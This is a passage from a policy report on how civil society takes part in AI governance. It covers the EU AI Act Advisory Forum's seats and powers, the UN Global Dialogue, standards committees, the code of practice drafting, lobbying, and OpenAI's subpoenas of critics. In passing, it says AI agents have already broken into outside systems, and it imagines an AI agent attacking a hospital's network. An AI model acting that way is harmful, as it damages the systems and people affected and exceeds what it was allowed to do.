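The lawsuit has not made the government release any of the framework's text. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The refusal may not have broken that agreement, because such agreements often cover only what an agency will search for and by when, and leave it free to claim exemptions.

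As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. The judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether ONCD's reasons are valid. But judges usually defer to officials on national security, and a ruling could take many months. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would get only records that already exist. A court can't order the government to write clear criteria for trusted partners if it has none, or to resume publishing CAISI's test results.

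### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office are both more open than the White House, but about different things:

| | White House framework | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | Classified threshold | Depends largely on what companies agree to share | Public: presumed for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
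| What developers must do | Secret | Little is compulsory | Public, in the AI Act and code of practice |
| Results for named models | None published | Some published | Companies' full reports stay with the office |

Among government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute is the best at publishing results. For example, it gave enough detail about the Zero Energy cyber test for outsiders to question the result. But the institute decides what to publish, and it depends on companies for early access to models. It did not get early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

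The AI Office is best on rules. Europeans know what the office can demand from a developer, but generally can't see what it gets.

People can request records from both bodies. The institute is part of a government department, so it's subject to the UK's Freedom of Information Act. Officials who want to withhold commercial information, or most national security information, must weigh the public interest in releasing it. US law doesn't require this for properly classified records. But the British act completely exempts information supplied by the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre advised on the Zero Energy test, so a request for that test's design would probably fail. A request about how the institute chooses which models to test would be more likely to succeed.

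In the EU, people can ask for documents held by the European Commission, which includes the AI Office. The Commission can withhold documents to protect public security. It can also withhold them to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The AI Act separately requires the office to protect trade secrets. Someone who is refused can complain to the European Ombudsman for free or go to court.

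Neither the institute nor the AI Office appears to have faced a public legal fight like Protect Democracy's, so it's hard to predict how either would respond to a determined requester. The European rules are already online in the code of practice, but a group would have to fight for the reports that companies submit under it.

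## How many seats does civil society hold on AI governance bodies, and what power comes with them?

Freedom of information requests can show what officials have already done, but a seat on a governance body should let civil society influence them before they act. The most formal seats so far are on the Advisory Forum, which the EU's AI Act created to advise the European Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit. Of the Forum's 174 appointed members, 36 represent registered nonprofits, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a staff member on the Forum.

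The Forum can only advise. The United Nations has opened a much larger meeting on AI to civil society, but that meeting can't bind anyone either.

### Nine months without a Forum

The AI Act requires a "balanced selection of stakeholders" on the Forum, including industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 67*, calls for balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between smaller and larger companies among commercial members, but doesn't give any numbers.

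Applications for the Advisory Forum closed on 14 September 2025, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025). The Commission didn't name the members until 1 June 2026, and the Forum first met on 19 June, nine months after the deadline.

ECNL says that EU officials meanwhile worked without structured outside advice on the guidelines for prohibited and high-risk uses of AI, and on the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) criticised officials for discussing the Omnibus at "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry. If the Forum had been set up earlier, it could have advised on the guidelines and the Omnibus, but only if officials had asked it to.

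In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals said in a joint letter of protest, which Statewatch published, that the Commission's AI Office hadn't adequately answered several requests for a timeline. The signatories included the European Disability Forum, the European Network Against Racism and the European Public Service Union.

The letter's signatories welcomed the office's occasional consultations with public interest groups, but thought that informal access favoured groups with contacts in Brussels. They also argued that a shared forum would help each side understand the others' positions. That is an advantage over private meetings, because a consumer group can't rebut a company's claim if it never hears it.

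The Commission appointed the Forum about a month after EDRi publicised the letter. The letter may have sped up the appointment, but officials had hundreds of applications to assess and had probably done most of that work already.

### Who holds the 174 seats

The European Commission accepted roughly one in four of more than 700 applications. Nonprofits make up 36 of the members, or 21%. ECNL concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that focus on rights and the public interest, but an organisation's legal form only roughly indicates whose interests it represents.

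Academics are the most obvious omission from the count. The Act lists academia separately from civil society, and a university may not appear among the registered nonprofits, though a professor who studies discrimination in hiring software might agree with a rights group on most questions. The count may also omit trade unions. *Recital 150*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the "social partners", meaning unions and employers' organisations, in civil society, but some of these may have a legal form other than registered nonprofit.

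The count also leaves out the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which has a permanent seat in addition to the 174. The EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies also have permanent seats. But the 36 could include a few members who should be counted as commercial, because a trade association can be a nonprofit and still represent companies.

This makes it hard to say whether the Commission met its duty of balance. If balance meant giving half the appointed seats to non-commercial interests, they would need 87. Assuming all 36 nonprofit members count, 51 of the other 138 would have to be academics, union representatives or similar, which is quite possible. The Commission could therefore have obeyed the law while giving rights groups only a fifth of the seats.

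The Commission also picked its own advisers, much as AI companies pick their own evaluators. It had to choose people with recognised expertise in AI, and it says in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it also aimed for gender and geographical balance. If civil society groups had nominated some members, the Commission would have had less control over the advice it receives.

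### What 36 votes could do

In July, ECNL listed the Forum's rules of procedure and its choice of co-chairs as unresolved. On 16 November, members adopted the rules and elected two co-chairs for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office represents non-commercial views. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-powered predictive analytics, represents commercial views.

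Civil society now holds one of the Forum's two top posts through Lázaro Cabrera, whose organisation signed the April letter protesting the Commission's delay.

The Commission's announcement says the rules cover decision-making but doesn't explain how votes work. Its standard rules for expert groups, which the European Ombudsman quotes, are one possible model. Under those rules, a group tries to reach consensus and, if it has to vote, decides by a simple majority of its members.

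If the Forum did the same and gave each appointed member one vote, an opinion would need 88 votes. If all 36 nonprofit members voted together, they would still need votes from 52 of the other 138 members, or about 38%.

Absences would make this harder, because a majority of all members is required, however many attend. If 40 of the others missed the meeting, the nonprofit members would still need 52 votes from the remaining 98, which is more than half.

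The other members won't all vote the same way. Many academics may side with rights groups, and small companies sometimes may too, for instance when they build products on a large developer's model and want to know more about how the developer tested it. A large developer would probably prefer to disclose less. The nonprofit members could plausibly find 52 allies on disclosure, but would have more trouble with a proposal that created paperwork for small companies.

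They could also make use of a vote they lost, because the standard rules let members who vote against an opinion, or abstain, attach their reasons to it. A written dissent is more useful on an advisory body than in a parliament, because the majority's opinion isn't binding either, and a well-argued dissent might persuade an official who finds the majority's reasoning weak.

### When the Commission has to ask

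Under Article 67, the Forum may prepare opinions and recommendations "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The article gives it no express power to issue an opinion that neither body has requested, so officials who expect unwelcome advice on a subject can choose not to ask for it.

The Commission does have to consult the Forum in two situations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). One is when it prepares a request for a technical standard, which the European standards bodies then write to turn general legal duties into detailed instructions. The other is when it drafts "common specifications", its own substitute for a standard. It can write these if, for example, the standards bodies refuse the job, miss the deadline or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights.

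The Forum's right to be consulted could matter a lot for capability evaluations. Common specifications can cover the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to have complied with the duties they cover. If the Commission ever wrote common specifications for testing frontier models, it would have to consult the Forum first, and rights groups could argue for tests of discrimination as well as weapons knowledge.

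But the Commission wouldn't have to reply. The European Commission's *Article 41*, on common specifications, requires explanations from almost everyone else:

- A company that doesn't follow a specification must justify its alternative.
- A member state that thinks a specification falls short must explain why in detail.
- The Commission must then assess the member state's explanation and, if appropriate, amend the specification.

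The Forum gets no such assessment. If it recommended that developers publish how many attempts a model got at each task and how many tasks the testers discarded, the Commission could leave both out of the specification without saying why. Members wouldn't know whether officials had found a flaw in the idea, given in to companies or not read the advice.

At the November meeting, the AI Office chose which subjects to propose for advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents in small groups. Both subjects are sensible, since children's organisations care about companions and AI agents have already broken into outside systems.

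The office has also set up a separate Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes systemic risk and evaluation methods. The most technical questions about testing will probably go to the panel, even though civil society's formal seats are on the Forum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that leaders of the two bodies discussed how to work together at the Forum's meeting, and again two days later when both met the AI Board.

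In November, AI Office staff briefed forum members on enforcement, incidents and how far AI is automating AI research. A rights group that knows what worries officials can prepare better arguments, even if it can't put them to a vote.

With so many members, though, each gets little time to speak. If each appointed member spoke for two minutes, one round would take almost six hours, and the Act requires only two meetings a year. Most of the detailed work will have to happen in subgroups. A rights group with one member among ten in a subgroup on AI agents could have more influence there than all 36 nonprofit members have in a full meeting.

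Groups without a seat can still answer public consultations. In November, the Commission published a draft template for assessing how certain high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights, and it is taking feedback until 15 January 2027. According to Uuk, the AI Office developed the draft with input from the Fundamental Rights Agency. Forum members' main advantage is that they can comment before such a draft exists, if the Commission asks them early enough.

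### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN took a different approach, with no fixed membership. In August 2025, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

Consultations for the Dialogue began in January and drew more than 1,500 written submissions, IT-Online reported. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, found in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent more of them than any other type of participant, and that over half came from Asia and Africa. Contributors could also suggest how to organise the Dialogue and which existing initiatives it should build on. Aneja and Gupta praise this openness but say it is unclear how much the suggestions will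 affect what happens.

Organisations outside government needed accreditation to attend the dialogue, and nobody could take part in a personal capacity, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A worker whose employer used AI to set her pay, for example, could attend only as part of an organisation, though anyone could watch online.

The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Their later summary gives higher figures. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts them at more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. Those organisations include companies, universities and international bodies,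 so the figure doesn't show what share of the participants came from civil society.

Most of them can't have spoken in the main hall. The programme gave governments three and a half hours of high-level plenary time and everyone else one hour, and the two groups shared a closing session of an hour and a half. At three minutes each, 20 speakers would have filled the one hour.

The smaller thematic discussions offered more chances to take part. The United Nations invited other organisations as well as governments to apply to co-chair them, and participants could sign up in advance to speak. But the discussions ran two at a time, and the one on safe and trustworthy AI overlapped with the one on human rights. A group that could send only one person had to choose between them, even if it thought safety tests should cover discrimination and so had reason to attend both.

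### Who was missing and what civil society wants next time

Five civil society coalitions reviewed the meeting in the read-out report that the Global Network Initiative published. They thanked the co-chairs for trying to include a wide range of people, but said that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented and that governments had few direct exchanges with other participants. Their requests for the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, are mostly practical:

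- help with visas, especially for people from the Global South
- online and regional consultations beforehand
- enough plenary speaking roles for civil society groups from developing countries
- clear confirmation for everyone on the speakers' list, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels
- a way to contribute for people who can't attend or don't get to speak

The request about confirmation suggests that some speakers weren't sure they would get to speak. That would be easy to fix, but giving civil society more plenary time would be harder, because governments would have to give up some of their own time or the meeting would have to last longer.

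The coalitions also want the trustworthiness of AI systems judged by standard benchmarks based on human rights law, rather than by measures chosen by the companies that sell them. For AI used in medicine, courts and welfare, they want compulsory minimum levels of performance for different groups of people. The fair housing groups that wrote to NIST likewise wanted results broken down by race and disability, but they didn't ask for minimum levels.

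The United States, which Aneja and Gupta describe as outside the Dialogue or on its edges, was another important absence. Many of the leading frontier developers are American, so even a strong message from Geneva would have had trouble reaching the government with the most power over them.

### A summary that nobody negotiated

The Dialogue couldn't bind anyone because the General Assembly set it up as a place for discussion. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the meeting produces only a summary by the co-chairs. Governments don't negotiate or agree to the summary, which reduces its political weight.

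An unnegotiated summary also has an advantage for civil society. The co-chairs could have included a sentence about surveillance or corporate liability on their own authority, whereas any government can object to such a sentence when governments negotiate a text line by line.

The five coalitions tried to take advantage of this. They asked for a summary that called for bans or moratoria on uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, such as mass biometric surveillance and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from biological weapons. They also wanted the summary to make a precautionary approach the starting point for developing AI.

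The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the summary's four areas of emerging agreement: AI's benefits and risks, unequal access to technology and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of them includes a ban, a moratorium or the precautionary approach. Civil society won some general language about rights, which many governments would have accepted anyway.

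The new scientific panel has limits too. Its 40 members write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. They can report that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing their risks, as they did in their preliminary report, but they can't tell governments how to respond.

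Aneja and Gupta think the meeting still achieved something, because concerns activists had raised for years, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, reached a high-level forum of governments. But they say both the meeting and the panel's report rarely identified who was responsible for the harms, and the meeting largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. They want formal ways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and recommendations. That would give these groups more influence than extra speaking time, since someone who speaks for three minutes has no say in what the co-chairs write afterwards.

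### The ITU's new commission

Two days after the Dialogue ended, civil society groups publicised an open letter about the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, was setting up. More than 45 organisations, academics and other experts signed the letter, which asked for strong representation of civil society and academia on the commission, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

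They argued that people increasingly see global discussions of digital policy as undemocratic, and that governments and companies shouldn't be the only ones shaping the rules for AI. They also pointed out that the ITU has supported the idea that civil society should help govern the internet alongside governments and business since the World Summit on the Information Society two decades ago.

The appeal to history is clever because the groups are asking the ITU only to be consistent. But ECNL's account of the letter doesn't specify how many seats they want, who should fill them or what powers those people should have. The ITU could appoint two well-known academics and say it had listened. If the groups had requested a quarter of the seats, with civil society nominating the candidates, it would have been easier to check whether the ITU had complied, though the request would also have been easier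 to refuse. It is still unclear how many seats the groups will get or what the commission will be able to do.

### Invitations to the AI summits

Civil society's place is even less secure at the international AI summits, which began in Britain in November 2023. The host government decides whom to invite, and the host changes each time, so a group that attends one summit has no right to attend the next.

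At the British summit, seven invited organisations and five invited experts issued a joint statement, the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. They said that only "a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI had been invited, and that they couldn't speak for all affected communities. They wanted more people from outside the Global North, and warned that treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts would concentrate power further.

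The signatories, who included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, also asked for laws requiring independent tests of AI systems. They wanted regulators and researchers to set the terms of evaluators' access. Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic still set most of those terms for embedded evaluators. The guests' invitations gave them no power to make governments act on their requests.

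It is unclear whether the hosts of the next three summits, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, invited a wider range of groups. The safety pledge that companies signed in Seoul left public involvement optional. Around the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a network led by the Global Network Initiative and an Indian law centre also sent submissions to the UN Dialogue, so at least some groups were using the summit to prepare for a more open process. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

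### Seats and duties compared

| | EU Advisory Forum | UN Global Dialogue | ITU commission | AI summits, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society seats | 36 of 174 from registered nonprofits, plus any unions and others outside that count | No fixed seats; open to accredited groups | Unclear; groups asked for strong representation | No fixed seats; few groups invited in 2023 |
| Who appoints or admits | European Commission | United Nations, through accreditation | Unclear | Host government |
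| Powers | Advice on request; the Commission must consult it on requests for standards and on common specifications | Discussion | Unclear | Discussion; governments and companies may make voluntary pledges |
| Duty to respond | None in Articles 67 or 41 | None | Unclear | None |
| Published records | Members, meetings and an annual report | Webcast, transcripts and co-chairs' summary | Unclear | Vary by host |

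The UN admitted far more organisations than the Forum has members, but the Forum has a stronger position because the law requires the Commission to consult it on two subjects. A group with enough staff for only one of these bodies would probably do better to choose the Forum, at least if it cares about European rules on testing.

More seats on the Forum might help civil society less than requiring the Commission to respond to advice. With 88 seats, civil society could pass any opinion under the hypothetical voting rule, but the Commission could still ignore it without comment. If the Commission had to publish its reasons for rejecting advice, including advice in written dissents, the present 36 members could get an answer that journalists and the European Parliament could examine. They would still have to wait for the Commission to ask about the subject.

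Article 67 doesn't stop the Commission from promising such answers voluntarily. If it won't, the Forum could list each recommendation, along with what the Commission did about it, in the annual report that the Act requires the Forum to publish.

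## What keeps public interest groups out or weak?

No rule bars public interest groups from the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act, but few can spare the staff. The Act's Advisory Forum has to meet only twice a year, while keeping up with the standards committee is "a full-time job", according to Natalia Giorgi, who follows it for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). In other cases, officials have held meetings that only companies could attend, and OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics.

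### The committee that writes AI Act standards

CEN and CENELEC, two of the private bodies that write technical standards for the EU, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to handle AI. Its standards will spell out what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply, so most companies will probably follow them. The committee's work covers bias, so its decisions could largely determine what the maker of a hiring tool has to check.

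The two bodies don't publish a list of the committee's members. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers at the observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, identified 143 of them, mostly through LinkedIn:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
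| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The European Commission, by contrast, says that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts in a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group began in March 2025.

The two results may be closer than they look. In the observatory's sample, 65 people, or 45%, worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent in the survey, they and those 65 would form a majority. The observatory's list is also incomplete, since the Commission says the committee has more than 200 experts. Consultants may be overrepresented on the list if they are more likely than civil servants to advertise their membership on LinkedIn. Outsiders can't check the survey, because its results are on an internal platform that requires a login.

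Neither count shows who has the most influence. National standards bodies cast the formal votes after each agrees its position with a national committee. A multinational can join these committees in every country where it has a branch. One expert told the observatory that people from seven countries made very similar points at one meeting, and that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, although they must present their committee's agreed position. Two of the 89 members of Britain's national committee came from civil society.

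EU law gives four organisations a special right to take part on behalf of consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, but they have no vote. They can still influence a draft because the experts who write it work by consensus. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, and Small Business Standards runs the risk management group. Civil society members told the observatory that they were improving protections for fundamental rights.

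Public interest groups start at a disadvantage when standards are drafted. Kris Shrishak, who took part for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A large company can submit its internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to that text, the less the company has to change. One nonprofit's expert waited nine months to get access to the documents.

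The EU funds the four organisations, but the money is for standards of every kind. On average, ANEC gets €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000. If a specialist costs €90,000 a year, ETUC's grant pays for about four people to cover every industry. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets the four organisations' costs. That may be true of their current work, but those costs exclude any meetings they skip for lack of staff.

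A dispute over an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, suggests what can happen when public interest groups are absent. Large technology companies wanted the EU to use it for quality management, but it dealt with risks to an organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 told the observatory that nobody had challenged the standard's approach to risk internationally until JTC 21 considered it for use in regulation. The four organisations have no automatic right to attend the international committee. JTC 21 declined to adopt the standard wholesale, and the Commission later judged it unsuitable.

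### The complaint about secrecy

JTC 21's code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identities and employers. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission cited the same code as evidence that the process was transparent.

In May 2025, the observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission took 108 days to reply that it held none of these. Its officials attend the meetings as observers. The platform shows them only which national body appointed each expert, so the officials who will approve the standards can't look up who employs the experts writing them.

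The observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including publishing affiliations and minutes and making consultants name their clients. The Commission objected that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies and their expertise. This is a good reason not to copy that rule, but it doesn't justify hiding who the companies' experts are. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

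The decision came on 25 November 2026, 16 months after the complaint. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho rejected the observatory's main complaint. She found no maladministration because the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve civil society more. But she gave some support to the observatory's remedy, encouraging the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and making several suggestions.

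### Two tracks for the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI bears more directly on capability evaluations, because it tells developers which risks to assess. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it from September 2024, and that some 1,000 participants could give feedback at plenary sessions and workshops. Participants could also comment in writing. For example, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited them to complete a survey by 30 March. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

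Companies that develop the models had a second route. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes how the two tracks differed:

| | Model developers | Civil society and other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated meetings with the drafters | Many workshops | One for civil society, after the third draft |
| Asking questions | Direct contact with the chairs | Questions submitted beforehand, with the most popular taken first |
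| Responding during large meetings | Could also use their own workshops | Emojis, but no chat or way to unmute |
| Records of the developers' workshops | Attended in person | Never received the promised minutes, according to participants |

Participants could apply to speak, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion. The European Writers Council asked for a list of participants and didn't get one, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said officials told groups at the civil society workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

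Google was right by headcount when it complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. The Commission invited only about 30 companies to the developers' workshops and nearly 400 organisations to the whole process. But the 13 experts wrote the text and the participants didn't vote on it, so time with the experts mattered more than numbers in a plenary.

Rights groups had not yet had a dedicated meeting to argue their side when the third draft moved "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list. Google and Microsoft had asked the drafters for this change in identical wording. The wording is strong evidence that the companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same source. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters may have had their own reasons.

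Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain partly defended the process. Because the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society, the process could be seen as a compromise that let civil society in and gave developers direct access. Developers also know which tests they can run, which justifies holding workshops with them but not the failure to send out the minutes.

The imbalance apparently continued. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

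That month the observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's consultants, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The consultants prepared meetings and, according to insiders, summarised written comments for the drafters. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Another belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers, and the third, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. They are still worth disclosing, because someone summarising hundreds of comments can easily leave out an objection.

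The Commission didn't answer the investigators' questions before publication. In June, the two groups said the Commission still hadn't responded to their concerns about the consultants, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

Reporters Without Borders withdrew from drafting the code. Other groups stayed because they feared that it would be even weaker without them, though one representative worried that staying helped to legitimise it.

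### Lobbying and election money

Companies can also lobby officials outside any formal process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) used internal documents and lobbying data to argue that technology companies had disproportionate access to EU policymakers that year, often at the highest level. It argued that the companies used this access to fend off most of the planned requirements for the models behind products like ChatGPT. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EUs roll back of digital rights* compared the Commission's later proposals to loosen digital rules with what companies had asked for. Such comparisons can show that companies got what they wanted, but not whether officials would have proposed it anyway.

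In the United States, companies and their investors can also spend heavily on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic, also an AI company, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. A tenants' or disability group whose concerns interest neither side has no comparable backer.

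### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, were part of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called them overly broad and saw them as intimidation.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53, received a subpoena from OpenAI in early August, and that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another addressed to him personally. The legislature was then still considering the bill. According to a news report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI wanted documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode and any of Encode's communications with him or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there weren't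 any.

The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure.

The explanation is fairly plausible for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the case. A company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for outside support. The explanation is less convincing for the Midas Project. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the group had never spoken to Musk or taken money from him, and that it would happily have told OpenAI so. OpenAI didn't have to take his word for it, but it could have asked him by letter first.

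Whatever OpenAI intended, the burden of the subpoena was very uneven. Johnston was the Midas Project's only employee when a man brought the subpoena to his home on 19 August, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). While he worked on it, nobody at the group was checking system cards. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news stories about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. If he is right about the insurers' reasons, the subpoena did lasting damage without OpenAI winning anything in court.

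The subpoenas didn't silence Encode or the Midas Project. Encode saw SB 53 become law, and six months after the subpoena the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law. Groups that decided to keep quiet would be much harder to find. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the foundation, which might also fund them.

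### Four letters in four months

Advocates also make it easier for officials to ignore them by campaigning separately. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters on AI governance from July to October 2026:

| Letter | Organiser | Signatories | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | AI company employees, with help from two nonprofits | 1,386 employees of frontier companies | Competition that leaves too little time for safety |
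| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September) | AI Evaluator Forum | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Evaluators' access and independence |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) | Researchers at Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Principles for independent evaluation |
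| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* (October) | A project led by the Global Network Initiative and an Indian law centre | 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mostly from the Global South | Human rights, inequality and weak regulators |

All four letters respond to the speed of AI development and call for independent oversight. Three also support shared standards. The evaluators want standard terms of access, *Trust Needs Evidence* calls for results that people can compare across countries, and the human rights letter calls for companies, civil society and technical experts to develop assessment frameworks together.

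Pielemeier found that relatively few people had signed more than one letter, and blamed a "critical lack of stakeholder coordination". He has some reason to emphasise this problem, because he runs the Global Network Initiative, which has a project to build such coordination. The small overlap also partly reflects who could sign. *Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of frontier companies, so a lawyer at a rights group couldn't have signed it.

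The different priorities are a bigger problem than the signature counts. A company that gives six evaluators good access to its training records can say it has responded to the demand for independent oversight, and the evaluators' letter provides a clear list to work from. It could do this without consulting anyone in Nairobi or Delhi. The letters have just over 1,800 signatures in total. More than three quarters come from company employees, and fewer than 5% are on the human rights letter. A busy official who judged the letters by number of signatures would hear mostly from the industry's own staff.

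Separate letters have advantages too. A group of evaluators can write precise terms for access because it doesn't have to negotiate them with 80 other organisations, and a joint text might have been too vague to hold anyone to. The groups could still include one or two identical demands in their separate letters, such as requiring companies and governments to publish who took part in an assessment and what they did with the advice.

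### The case for fewer people in the room

Some people would say these obstacles are partly useful. A process that consults everyone may finish too late, and large groups can obscure expert advice or let a well-organised minority block a decision.

The Commission has told the Ombudsman that it is concerned about delays in JTC 21. But the best-documented delay, of more than a year, came from the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which large companies were pushing. Accepting their proposal would have been quicker but would have left the EU with a standard that addressed the wrong kind of risk. The code of practice took about ten months with some 1,000 participants, and missed its legal deadline by ten weeks. That suggests broad consultation needn't take years, though the drafters kept it manageable partly by giving most participants very little chance to speak.

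Urgency is also easy to claim. In a case unrelated to AI, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of proposals, and recommended that it prepare even urgent ones in a transparent, evidence-based and inclusive way. In an emergency, such as an AI agent attacking a hospital's network, officials shouldn't wait for a plenary and can explain themselves afterwards, but writing a standard that will apply for years isn't an emergency.

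The argument about expertise is strongest for the details of a test, and the Commission is right that standards need engineers who know how companies build AI systems. But those engineers may know little about how a hiring tool treats disabled applicants. In *Beyond Code*, Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) interviewed six civil society participants in European AI negotiations and concluded that both technical difficulty and poor arrangements for participation kept groups out. Six interviews by a team of students can't settle the question, but the finding fits what happened with the code, where participants had points to make and couldn't unmute themselves to make them.

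Fear that public interest groups would have a veto explains these cases least well. The four public interest and small business organisations have no vote in JTC 21, and participants in the code's plenaries couldn't block any of its text. The companies came much closer to having a veto, because the code was voluntary and would have had little effect if they had all refused to sign. Meta's top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and it didn't sign.

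### What new rules could fix

Officials could remove several of these obstacles cheaply:

| Change | What it would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
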